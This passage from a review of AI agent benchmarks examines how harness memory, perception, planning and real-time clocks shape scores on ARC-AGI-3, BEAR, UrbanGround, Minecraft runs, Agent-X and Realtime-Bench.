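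*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built around that idea and tested mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Of these, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are for its competition, and almost nobody outside the foundation has access to them.

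Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and receives no instructions or goal. In one game, the player has to discover that black pieces move with their reflections in a mirror line, and that the pieces must cover every yellow target. Later levels add a second mirror that the player can move. The games contain no words or familiar symbols. Nothing changes until the player acts, so the games don't test real-time response.

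The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level, let h be the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first attempt at the game, and let a be the number the model took. The model's score for the level is (h/a)², capped at 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero. If people need 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Thinking and using tools do not count as actions.

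Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 three times as much. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that finishes the first four of six levels at human speed gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48%. The final score is the average over all games.

This makes 100 a demanding score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The average can be this low because h comes only from the people who finished each level. The score does not isolate memory, since players waste actions by misreading the screen or planning badly as well as by forgetting what a button does and having to press it again.

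### VISTA's archive of images

VISTA sends the model a picture of the game, enlarged to 512 × 512 pixels. It also saves every frame, including those of short animations, at full quality outside the model's context. The model can request any of these frames by turn number and enlarge any part of one. A second tool returns the exact colours in a chosen area. The model can also keep two text files, one for what it has learned about the game and one for its current plans. When its context is nearly full, it writes a summary and continues from that, with its notes and the complete archive still available.

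With this harness, no image goes unrecorded. The remaining problem is retrieval, since the model may still forget that a useful image exists or request the wrong one. The archive also lets the model reread an image that it misread the first time, which a text summary doesn't allow.

Han and colleagues give an example of each use. In one game, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map after the board reset, which is clearly memory recall. In another, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple mark. This is closer to visual grounding, because the difficulty was in seeing the detail.

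Claude Opus 5.0 scored 40.68 on the 25 public games with the official harness and 100.00 with VISTA. With VISTA, it finished every level of every game in 7,302 actions, 57.4% fewer than the human reference of 17,135. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00. It lost points on only one game, in which it took 1,135 actions and people needed 776. Three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores between 98.90 and 99.23, so chance had little effect on the scores.

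### How much of the gain came from memory

The improvement of 59 points for Opus 5.0 is not a measure of memory. The two runs differed in whether the model received text or images, in its reasoning effort and in the limits on time and actions, as well as in what it could remember. Han and colleagues did not separate these factors for Opus 5.0, but they did add them one at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol:

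| Change to the harness | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, with each frame as a grid of numbers | 13.33 | |
| Images in place of the numbers | 47.32 | 34.0 |
| More time and actions | 51.66 | 4.3 |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.82 | 14.2 |
| Two files for notes | 70.05 | 4.2 |
| Archive of past images, with the tool to inspect them | 94.10 | 24.1 |
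| Tool for reading exact colours | 99.00 | 4.9 |

The continuous conversation and the notes clearly serve memory, and together they added 18.4 points, a fifth of the total gain. Including the archive raises this to 42.4 points, or half. By this count, memory accounts for between a fifth and a half of the improvement, depending on how much the archive helped by letting the model revisit earlier material rather than examine it more closely.

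Some of the gain came from looking closely. Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same inspection tools on 39 visual puzzles, such as mazes and tangled lines. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 63.2%, even though each puzzle had a single image and required no memory of earlier ones. They did not report a test that separates close inspection from memory on ARC-AGI-3, such as letting the model enlarge only the current frame and then adding access to older ones.

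Replacing numbers with images produced the largest gain, part of which may come from better memory rather than better perception. A frame takes up about 4,000 tokens as numbers and about 308 as an image. The official harness sends up to seven frames after each action, so one action could use about 28,000 tokens with numbers or 2,200 with images. When the context is full, the harness deletes the oldest turns, so the model can see much more of its own past with images. Han and colleagues suspect that the smaller size explains some of the gain.

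A second test supports this suspicion. Replacing the images with grids of numbers in the finished harness left performance about the same, although the model used more than twice as many tokens. The images added 34 points when they were the first change but almost nothing when they were the last. As in GPTNT, the gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. The 34-point gain is also less certain than the others because the baseline score comes from OpenAI and ARC Prize, who ran the model through a different interface.

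OpenAI's own experiment changed how the model's memory was handled but kept the numeric input. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI kept that reasoning and summarized old turns instead of deleting them, a technique called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. This is the cleanest evidence that lost memory, rather than poor visual perception, caused much of the original low score.

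With the archive in place, cutting the context from 200,000 tokens to 100,000 lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Making the images harder to read had a larger effect. When Han and colleagues rendered the same games in 3D, the score fell to 84.12 and the number of actions more than doubled. VISTA largely solved the memory problem in these games but left some of the grounding problem unsolved, which the plain 2D graphics had hidden.

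### Results on non-public games

Han and colleagues tested only public games, all released before Claude Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they acknowledge that the games may have been in the training data. A model that had already learned the rules would need fewer actions to work out how to play, and its score, which measures that efficiency, would be inflated.

VISTA appears to have no published result on the non-public games. The best substitute is ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which compares two other harnesses on the 55 semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, much like OpenAI's earlier experiment. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

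Memory therefore also affects performance in games that a model could not have seen in training. The result also suggests that a newer model can play these games almost perfectly without VISTA's image archive, at least when it can keep its own reasoning.

The effect of reasoning effort on scores also depended on the harness. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model probably used much of its reasoning to work out again what it had already understood a few turns earlier. Testing with that harness alone would therefore make these games seem to require a great deal of reasoning at every turn.

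Mixing scores from the public and non-public games can reverse a ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the public games, with an official 30.2% for Opus 5. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.68 with the official harness. Descriptions of the games' difficulty also differ. The foundation's original paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones.

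### Whether memory belongs to the model or the harness

In its original paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that a harness contaminates the measurement. The foundation wants to measure how well a model deals with something new, and a harness can contain much of its designers' understanding of the task. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that replays human moves and would give any model a score of 100% on all the public games.

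The foundation also found that harnesses can fail to generalise. It had researchers develop harnesses on three public games and then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The first result alone would have greatly overstated the model's ability. Parekh and colleagues kept GPTNT's harness minimal for a similar reason.

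OpenAI argues that a test without these aids does not measure the model in isolation either, because a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next and software must always select what to send again. The official harness discarded the private reasoning and the oldest turns. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the official test ran GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions its users would rarely encounter.

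The comparison with people strengthens OpenAI's argument. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and models under the same conditions as far as possible. The human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that keeps a model's reasoning arguably makes the conditions more alike. VISTA goes further by giving the model a perfect recording of every frame, which it can search and enlarge. The human players didn't even have a notepad. VISTA's score of 100.00 shows what a model can do with an excellent external memory, but the comparison with human efficiency is less fair than it looks.

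According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has since rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every user, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses and labels them separately.

VISTA falls mostly on the acceptable side of this line. It contains no rules or strategies for particular games, and Han and colleagues used the same tools with little change on browser games and still images. However, its prompt tells the model to finish "with as few game actions as possible", while the official prompt tells it only to win. Since the score depends on the number of actions, some of VISTA's efficiency may come from this instruction.

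GLM-5.3 Flash, a weaker open model, scored 66.93 with VISTA, so the score still depended heavily on how well a model used the archive. But differences between stronger models nearly vanished, with Opus 5.0 leading GPT-5.6 Sol by 27 points with the official harness and by one point with VISTA. The ceiling of 100 may hide a remaining difference in ability, but it is also quite possible that most of the original lead came from coping better with a harness that kept losing information.

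Both positions are valid, because the two sides want to measure different things. A minimal harness with the same rules for every model is a reasonable way to compare what models choose to write down, but a poor test of how well they can reason about a game, since a model that loses its earlier conclusions will look as if it never reached them. A developer choosing a model for a product should test it with the memory the product will have.

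## BEAR and UrbanGround: separating planning from its component skills

If the kettle robot never boils water, it may have planned badly, for example by lighting the burner before filling the kettle. It may also have planned well but failed at one step, because it mistook a cupboard for the sink or got stuck behind a chair. A low score on long tasks is therefore weak evidence of poor multi-step reasoning. To find out whether planning is at fault, a tester has to measure the other skills a plan relies on, or remove the need for them.

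### BEAR's fourteen skills

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BEAR*, took the first approach. They divided household tasks into 14 skills in five categories and wrote separate questions for each skill, 4,469 in all, about images and videos. Most are multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-5 did best of the 20 models they tested:

| Category | Skill | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
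| Pointing | Whole object | 70.0 | 55.0 | 95.5 |
| Pointing | Object described by its position | 63.7 | 42.5 | 92.0 |
| Pointing | Part of an object | 54.9 | 55.4 | 93.5 |
| Drawing a box | Whole object | 41.1 | 14.4 | 83.0 |
| Drawing a box | Object described by its position | 32.6 | 10.3 | 77.0 |
| Drawing a box | Part of an object | 35.2 | 17.7 | 82.0 |
| Trajectory | Path of a robot's gripper | 67.0 | 66.7 | 96.5 |
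| Trajectory | Path of a human hand | 67.3 | 66.0 | 94.0 |
| Trajectory | Path of an object | 49.7 | 48.3 | 89.0 |
| Spatial reasoning | Where an object is in the room | 72.3 | 64.5 | 94.5 |
| Spatial reasoning | How to get to it | 50.2 | 40.1 | 83.5 |
| Spatial reasoning | Its direction from the viewer | 47.0 | 44.0 | 88.5 |
| Task planning | What has happened so far | 59.7 | 52.0 | 87.5 |
| Task planning | What to do next | 61.0 | 49.0 | 92.0 |

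The figures for boxes are average IoU multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. GPT-5 was better at choosing the next action than at identifying an object's direction. After correction for guessing, it scored 48% on the first and 29% on the second.

Some of the low scores probably come from the answer format. Qwen2.5-VL was among the best models at locating things in Point-It-Out, yet its two versions scored 2 or less on every kind of bounding-box question in BEAR. They may well have written their coordinates in a format the scoring program wasn't written to read.

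### Episodes cut into single questions

A sixth category combines the skills in 35 episodes from AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Each episode is split into a chain of questions that each require one skill. In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues show an episode in which the goal is to wash an apple and put it on a blue plate. The model watches a video of what has happened so far and chooses the next action, which is to put the apple in the sink. It then answers where the sink is, how to get there, which direction it is in, which coloured dot marks it, and which arrow shows the right movement for the apple. The chain then continues with the next action.

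An episode counts as a success only if the model answers every question correctly. GPT-5 succeeded in 14 of the 35 episodes, or 40%, far more than one would expect from its scores on the separate skills. For the six questions about getting the apple into the sink, multiplying those scores gives 0.61 × 0.72 × 0.50 × 0.47 × 0.70 × 0.67, or about 5%. A model whose answers were independent would need to get 86% of the questions right to succeed in 40% of six-question episodes.

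The discrepancy has several likely causes. The simulated rooms are tidier than many of the scenes in the real photos and videos used for the separate questions, and choosing among three dots is easier than giving a location from scratch. Questions about the same room are also probably not independent, since a model that has recognised the sink can use that in several answers. Most importantly, the videos come from a finished recording, so if the model gives the wrong route to the sink, the next video still shows the robot in the right place. The episodes therefore test whether a model can make each decision when the plan is going well, not whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

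The baselines for whole episodes also look wrong. Qi and colleagues give 25% for random guessing, which is right for a single four-option question, but someone guessing would get six in a row right only about once in 4,000 attempts. Their figure of 92.5% for people fits 40 questions answered by five volunteers better than it fits 35 episodes. The gap between GPT-5 and people on episodes may therefore be smaller than the 52 points the paper implies.

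### What the failures were

Qi and colleagues examined the errors of GPT-4o, an older model, and found that perceptual and spatial skills accounted for 88% of its failures in the long episodes. Four of the six questions about the apple and the sink test those skills, so the figure would be 67% even if errors were spread evenly across the questions. The spatial category also includes finding a route, which many people would call planning.

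BEAR's analysis of errors in the 14 separate skills is more informative. It classed 54.8% of these errors as perceptual and 22.4% as reasoning errors, with the rest mixed. Even on the planning questions, the most common problem was misunderstanding an action in the video. For example, a model that does not recognise stirring can choose the wrong next step in a recipe even if it can list the steps correctly.

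To test whether perception was holding GPT-5 back, BEAR gave it tools that detect objects, estimate depth and keep a map of the scene. Its average score rose by 9.1 points from 52.2, which supports that diagnosis. But GPT-5 also received a notebook for past events and written advice, such as which way to turn a bottle cap, so better perception may not account for the whole gain.

### UrbanGround: good eyesight and lost routes

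*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a walkable 3D copy of Hong Kong, built from the government's map data, where an agent must continue from wherever its mistakes leave it. The agent sees the street in first person, and each action moves it for up to two seconds. It can open a map that marks its position but does not suggest a route. It has 150 actions to stop within 15 metres of its destination. The clock pauses while the model computes, so slow answers cannot cause a failure.

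The researchers tested local skills with multiple-choice questions about the surroundings. They tested navigation on short routes, where the destination is visible from the start, and on long routes, which usually cover several streets. The last two columns below compare the actual results on long routes with a simple prediction that treats each long route as five consecutive short routes with independent chances of success.

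| Model | Recognising things | Judging directions | Short routes | Long routes, predicted | Long routes, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.8 | 48.3 | 81.3 | 35.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 75.0 | 23.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.3 | 58.3 | 48.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.8 | 56.7 | 23.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
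| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Success on long routes ranged from 0.0% to 5.0% across the twelve models. The best model finished four of 80 routes and all twelve finished 12 of 960, too few for the ranking on long routes to mean much. Annotators completed every task within the same limit of 150 actions, which shows that the routes can be completed but not how often an ordinary person would succeed.

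Five legs is only an illustration, but no single number fits all the models. A long route would have to equal about 14 short ones to match GPT-5.6-Luna's result, and about two to match GPT-5.4's. The simplest explanation is that long routes require skills that short ones do not. When the destination is in view, an agent can keep walking towards it. On a long route, it has to match the map to the street, remember which way it was going and find a way around obstacles. Multiplying success rates on short routes cannot account for these skills.

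Orientation may be one such skill. The direction questions have four options, and Claude Opus 5, which tied for the best result, scored only 44% after correction for guessing. Memory recall may be another. The agent receives the current image and a text history, so it can recall a landmark it has passed only if it wrote about it. Ju and colleagues did not vary either skill while keeping the routes the same.

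Recognising things, by contrast, had little to do with success on short routes, where the task was to walk to a visible place. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two was only about 0.1. Poorer recognition at dusk also seemed to have little effect on navigation. Average accuracy on the local questions fell from 66% to 57%, but success on the same short routes fell only from 47% to 44%.

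### Progress that the agents lost

Ju and colleagues also rescored GPT-5.5's long routes as if each run had ended at the point closest to the destination. This oracle changes none of the agent's actions and simply removes the effect of later mistakes:

| GPT-5.5 on long routes | Where it stopped | Closest point |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Closer than at the start | 57.5% | 98.8% |
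| At least 20% closer | 33.8% | 67.5% |
| Average distance left, compared with the start | 98.9% | 67.3% |

On average, GPT-5.5 covered about a third of the distance to the goal at its closest point, then lost nearly all of that progress. Of the runs that got at least 20% closer at some point, about half ended less than 20% closer. Even stopping at the closest point every time would not have completed any route, so losing progress cannot be the only problem.

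The closest point makes the agent look a little better than it was, because almost any walk gets nearer to a destination at some moment. The measure also uses straight-line distance, so an agent that walks away from its goal to reach a footbridge appears to be losing ground even though it is following a good plan. In one example, GPT-5.5 used a ramp and a footbridge to get around a hedge. In another, it tried to cross the road directly towards the goal, met an obstacle in the middle and kept pressing forward. The second run looks like a planning failure, but a model that did not notice the obstacle would behave the same way.

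UrbanGround also closed roads during some routes and added moving pedestrians to others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 3.8%, but they were already almost zero on ordinary long routes, so they cannot show how much the changes hurt performance. Collision rates are more informative, as agents bumped into pedestrians in at least 76% of runs with every model, even though the pedestrians stood still while the model was computing.

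BEAR's results suggest that perception is the main weakness, while UrbanGround's suggest that the main weakness lies in what happens between one view and the next. These findings are compatible because BEAR resets the agent to the correct state before each question, which prevents mistakes from accumulating. UrbanGround has no such reset, so an agent that recognizes storefronts well can still fail after turning down the wrong street.

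### Replacing images with text

A tester can also describe the scene in words, which removes much of the need for visual perception. If the model then succeeds, it could presumably already plan the task, but if it still fails, poor visual perception does not fully explain the failure.

*Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with three games. In the easiest one to interpret, the player explores a network of four to eight rooms. One version shows a photo of each room, and the other gives its name, as in "You have entered Nursery". Both list the exits in words. Nearly every model did better with the names, so identifying rooms from photos was part of the difficulty.

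The other two games show how easily the comparison can go wrong. In one, two players work out whether they have the same picture. The image version used photos and puzzle pieces, while the text version used letter grids, so the content changed along with the format. In the other, one player describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out from three. When both versions used the same grids, some models did better with images and others with text. The score also combines how well a model plays with how often it follows the formatting rules, and switching to text could affect either.

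A text description can reveal too much or too little. The name "Nursery" supplies what the model was supposed to recognise in the photo, which is fine if the tester wants to remove perception. But a description that also said "the exit to the east is the quickest way" would remove some of the planning too. To avoid this, *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes two grid-based puzzle environments by listing the visible objects, their positions and the agent's orientation without revealing the state the agent has to reach.

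When *VisGym* drew four of its tasks with text characters instead of images, GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high. But on puzzles about moving matchsticks to correct an equation, every model did much better with images, probably because the characters distorted the digits. Open models did badly in both formats, so perception was not their only obstacle.

*LiveCraft* (2026) reports a newer result from the building and survival game Minecraft, with the clock paused and the same keyboard and mouse controls throughout. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.4 with screenshots alone, 38.6 with text alone, and 55.8 with screenshots and a written readout of its position, health, inventory and the block in front of it. The two sources evidently contained different useful information, so testing them only separately could wrongly suggest that perception made no difference. Three other systems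 did best with text alone, so adding screenshots seems to have lowered their scores.

Text can also show how much failure remains once perception is correct. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of household tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 74% of the time when the simulator supplied an accurate list of the visible objects, and 62% of the time when a vision model produced the list. Imperfect perception lowered success by about 12 points, while 26% of attempts failed for other reasons. Randomly deleting 40% of the objects from the accurate list reduced success only to 64%. The researchers suggest that the vision model did more harm because it kept making the same mistakes, whereas a randomly deleted object may be back on the list a moment later. That is plausible, but with only 45 tasks, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

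### A 27-hour plan without pixels

The longest plan of this kind comes from another Minecraft experiment. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a new world and one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon. This takes a long series of dependent steps: players must make tools, build a portal to another dimension, collect materials there, use them to find and open a second portal, and kill the dragon on the other side. The team succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

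The agents had no visual input. They wrote short programs with Mineflayer, a library for controlling Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back. A program could look up the type and position of nearby blocks, including blocks hidden behind solid rock. A plugin planned walking routes around obstacles. The run therefore tested almost no visual grounding, nor did it test the kind of local navigation that the agents in UrbanGround failed at.

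The game did not wait for the agents, but their programs could react much faster than a language model. To find the second portal, an agent threw an object that flies towards the portal, recorded its position every 50 milliseconds, repeated this from another place and calculated where the two flight paths would cross. The estimate was 43 metres off at a distance of 1.3 kilometres. For memory recall, the agents kept shared notes, including coordinates and lessons from earlier failures.

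The run therefore mainly tested planning, along with programming and teamwork, and the agents planned well but far from perfectly. They fought the dragon for nearly 14 hours, and it killed them 69 times. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring its health, but it took about 21 hours for one agent to point this out and work out how to reach them with piles of dirt. The agents could read the dragon's health directly, so errors in visual perception cannot explain the delay.

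The players died 605 times in total, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. A long plan can still succeed because Minecraft lets players retry failed steps. Faldor and colleagues describe the run in 13 steps. If each attempt at a step worked 30% of the time, a plan of that length would succeed about once in six million runs with one attempt per step, but 69% of the time with up to ten. Failures often do more than use up time, since a player who dies may lose valuable items, but the agents frequently recovered them. A tight limit on actions, like UrbanGround's, gives a model much less opportunity to retry.

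The run is strong evidence that current models can keep a plan going for more than a day when they receive accurate information about the world. It is weaker evidence about how often they can do so, because it was a single run on Easy difficulty and Gemini already knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training. It also does not prove that perception is the only obstacle to these agents doing the same from screenshots, since they would also have to aim, steer and react through a keyboard and mouse. A fair comparison would give the same agents the same goal and time limit, first with Mineflayer's text and then with screenshots, while keeping the programming tools in both.

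### Marking the steps instead of the outcome

Plans can also be graded step by step. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) does this for 828 tasks in which a model answers a question about images or videos using tools from a set of 14, such as a text reader, an object counter and a calculator. Each task has a reference sequence of about three steps, which GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. In the main results, GPT-4o was also the judge that scored each model's steps and final answer.

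| Model | Refers to the right things in the image | Chooses the right tool | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| o4-mini | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, and the first column is the benchmark's grounding score. GPT-4o had the best steps, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more correct answers. Those two models may have reached some answers by luck or from general knowledge, and may also have taken good routes that the reference did not include.

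The kettle robot illustrates the second possibility. Suppose the reference plan is to clear the sink, fill the kettle there and light the burner. Another robot leaves the dishes in the sink, carries the kettle to the bathroom, fills it, returns and lights the burner. This plan works just as well, but if the judge compares steps in order and gives zero to any step beyond the third, the robot gets no credit for lighting the burner, its fourth step. It may also lose marks for the first three steps because they do not match the reference. Extra checks lower the score in the same way, so a model that looks twice could score lower than one that looks once and happens to be right.

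Another problem is that GPT-4o drafted the reference sequences, judged the models' answers and was one of the models tested. Ashraf and colleagues also had a Qwen model and human graders mark the answers, and the models' ranking was consistent across judges. This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not simply favour its own answers as a judge. GPT-4o could still have had an advantage from the reference sequences, because every judge used the same ones. People had corrected these sequences, but a correct sequence can still reflect GPT-4o's way of solving a problem.

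Formatting also affects the results. Ashraf and colleagues found that 65% of the errors they counted for Gemini 1.5 Pro were breaches of the required format, such as invalid code or several tool calls in one step. The model's score of 0.04 for final answers is therefore a poor measure of its planning.

The failure analysis by Chen and colleagues has a similar weakness. They score a navigation agent's plan by how closely its path follows a reference path, so a different route of the same length could count as a planning error. Repairing a failed run with the reference path would not reveal the scoring mistake, because the reference path also leads to the destination.

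A fairer method is to check whether the agent has reached certain milestones, regardless of how it got there. For the kettle robot, the tester would check that the kettle is full and then that it is on a working burner. Minecraft's server keeps a record of this kind, which Faldor and colleagues used to confirm that the dragon was dead. The agent gets credit for any route that works, provided the tester includes only milestones that every valid plan must reach. "The sink is empty" would be a bad choice, because the robot that used the bathroom tap never needed an empty sink. A missed milestone shows where a plan stopped, but the tester still has to find out whether the agent chose the wrong step, misread the scene or failed to carry the step out.

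## Realtime-Bench: separating slow answers from wrong ones

UrbanGround ran on a paused clock, so none of its failures came from slow answers. If the kettle robot lets the water boil over with the clock running, it may have failed to notice the boiling, chosen to wait, or made the right choice after its four seconds were up. The outcome alone doesn't show which of these happened.

GPTNT compared those two clocks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a token clock, which measures time by the length of a model's answer instead of how long its provider's servers take to produce it.

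### Fifty tasks with deadlines

Realtime-Bench has 50 tasks in which the screen changes whether or not the agent acts. Thirty take place on imitation websites, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 479*, sorts into travel, e-commerce, service and security. In one task, the agent has to win a live auction without going over $3,600. The other twenty are arcade, puzzle, strategy and simulation games adapted from open-source versions. In Snake, the agent steers a moving snake until it has eaten five apples.

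The agent receives at most one screenshot per second and answers with one action, such as clicking, typing or holding down a key for a set time. To make grounding easier, the harness labels the elements the agent can use, as GPTNT's did, and also lists what each one is. For a continuous area such as a game board, the agent gives a position within a labelled region.

The harness also limits the agent's memory to roughly the last 10 to 20 screenshots and a longer written record of actions. Removing old material in blocks, rather than at every turn, lets providers reuse earlier computation, which saves wall-clock time.

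### Deriving the token-clock delay

Let f be the number of frames the environment offers per simulated second, so that one frame lasts 1/f seconds. Let B be the number of tokens a model can generate in the time of one frame. Each token then costs (1/f)/B seconds, or 1/(Bf). If a model generates n tokens before committing to an action, the action takes effect after a delay of

Δt = n/(Bf).

The count n includes hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. Tang and colleagues mainly used B = 64 and f = 1, so 64 tokens take one second and a 10-second deadline allows 640 tokens. If an answer takes longer than one frame, the model misses the frames that arrive while it is answering.

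One Realtime-Bench example uses Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning effort on the wall clock, noted its ten-second limit but kept rechecking the coordinates. It generated 1,501 tokens in 12.52 seconds and missed the deadline. On the token clock, with B set to 64 tokens per second, the same answer would have taken 1,501/64, or about 23.5 seconds. B would have to be at least 151 for an answer of that length to meet the deadline on that clock.

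In this example the token clock gives a longer time than the wall clock, but for short answers it usually gives a shorter one, because it leaves out the initial wait, network delays and slowdowns from busy servers. Suppose a provider needs two seconds to receive a screenshot and start answering, and then generates 120 tokens per second. A 30-token click takes 2.25 seconds on the wall clock and 0.47 seconds on the token clock. A 1,500-token answer takes 14.5 seconds on the wall clock and 23.4 seconds on the token clock.

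The paused clock is the limiting case in which B is unlimited and the delay is zero. The environment still advances one frame after each action, so a car can crash in the second before the next screenshot. Even a model that always chooses the best action might therefore score below 100% with the clock paused.

Tang and colleagues present the token clock as their own in the abstract, but they acknowledge in their review of earlier work that it resembles the one in *Real-Time Reasoning Gym*. That benchmark, by Wen, Ye and colleagues, also converts generated tokens into environment time at a shared rate.

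A shared rate keeps models from gaining an advantage by running on faster hardware, but it makes comparisons less fair in other ways. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so two models that write the same sentence can be assigned different response times. The rate also doesn't account for the extra computation a large model needs to produce each token. For Google's Live models, which normally reply in speech, the researchers excluded generated audio from the token count.

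### Success on the wall clock

Tang and colleagues tested 12 models in wall-clock time, nine of them at both low and high reasoning effort, and ran every task three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. Its highest success rate in a single run was 44%. At high effort, it averaged 42.7% and succeeded in all three runs on 36% of the tasks.

Astra, the best model, was largely consistent from one attempt to the next. At high effort, it completed 18 of the 50 tasks on all three attempts, 7 on some and 25 on none. If every task had the same 42.7% chance of success on every attempt, Astra would have completed only about 8% of them all three times, rather than 36%. Its failures therefore come mostly from particular tasks that it cannot do under these conditions, and much less from unlucky timing. The researchers instead take the 36% figure as a sign that even the best model struggles to be consistent.

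Speed alone does not bring success. Jev 1.13, a decision model that chooses from a list of actions instead of writing an answer, took about half a second per decision, compared with four seconds for Astra at high effort. Jev succeeded on 12% of the tasks on average, but this understates its performance on the tasks it attempted. It cannot read images, so it attempted only the web tasks, and the published rates add up only if the 20 games count as failures. On the web tasks alone, Jev succeeded in 18 of 90 attempts, or 20%, while Astra succeeded on 52%.

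These scores reflect both the model and the service that runs it. The researchers accessed some models directly through their developers and others through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to providers. A different route or heavier traffic could change a wall-clock score even if the model stayed the same.

### What the gaps between the clocks measure

Six of the models ran on all three clocks. At high reasoning effort, two of them had the same success rate when the clock was paused:

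| High reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock | Paused minus token | Token minus wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% | 40 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% | 36 points | 10 points |

Slow generation cannot explain the 30% that both models failed with the clock paused. Those failures come from wrong decisions, misread screens, or events too fast for one screenshot per second.

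The gap between the paused and token clocks measures how much worse a model does when each token it generates uses up time at the standard rate. Some of the gap comes from correct actions that arrive too late. Worse decisions can also contribute, because the prompt specifies which clock is running and the model may reason less when tokens use up time. To measure the effect of lateness alone, a tester could record the actions a model chose with the clock paused and replay them with a delay, but the recording would stop being useful once the delay changed what was on the screen.

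The gap between the token and wall clocks measures the difference between the standard charge and the time the model really took. It is tempting to call this the cost of slow servers, but it can be negative, as the results at low effort show:

| Low reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock, average of three runs | Seconds per decision on the wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 15% | 3.7 |
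| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60% | 24% | 13% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 13% | 3.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 15% | 1.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did worse on the token clock than on the wall clock, so its provider apparently served it faster than the token clock's standard timing. This model and GPT-Realtime-2 are streaming models, designed to take in a continuous feed and respond quickly.

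GPT-Realtime-2 and Claude Opus 5 both averaged 15.3% in real time, so a developer who saw only that score would treat them as equals. Pausing the clock raised Claude's success rate by 47 points and GPT-Realtime-2's by less than one. Claude often chose the right action but took too long, so faster servers would help it. GPT-Realtime-2 needs to make better decisions, because extra time barely improved its results.

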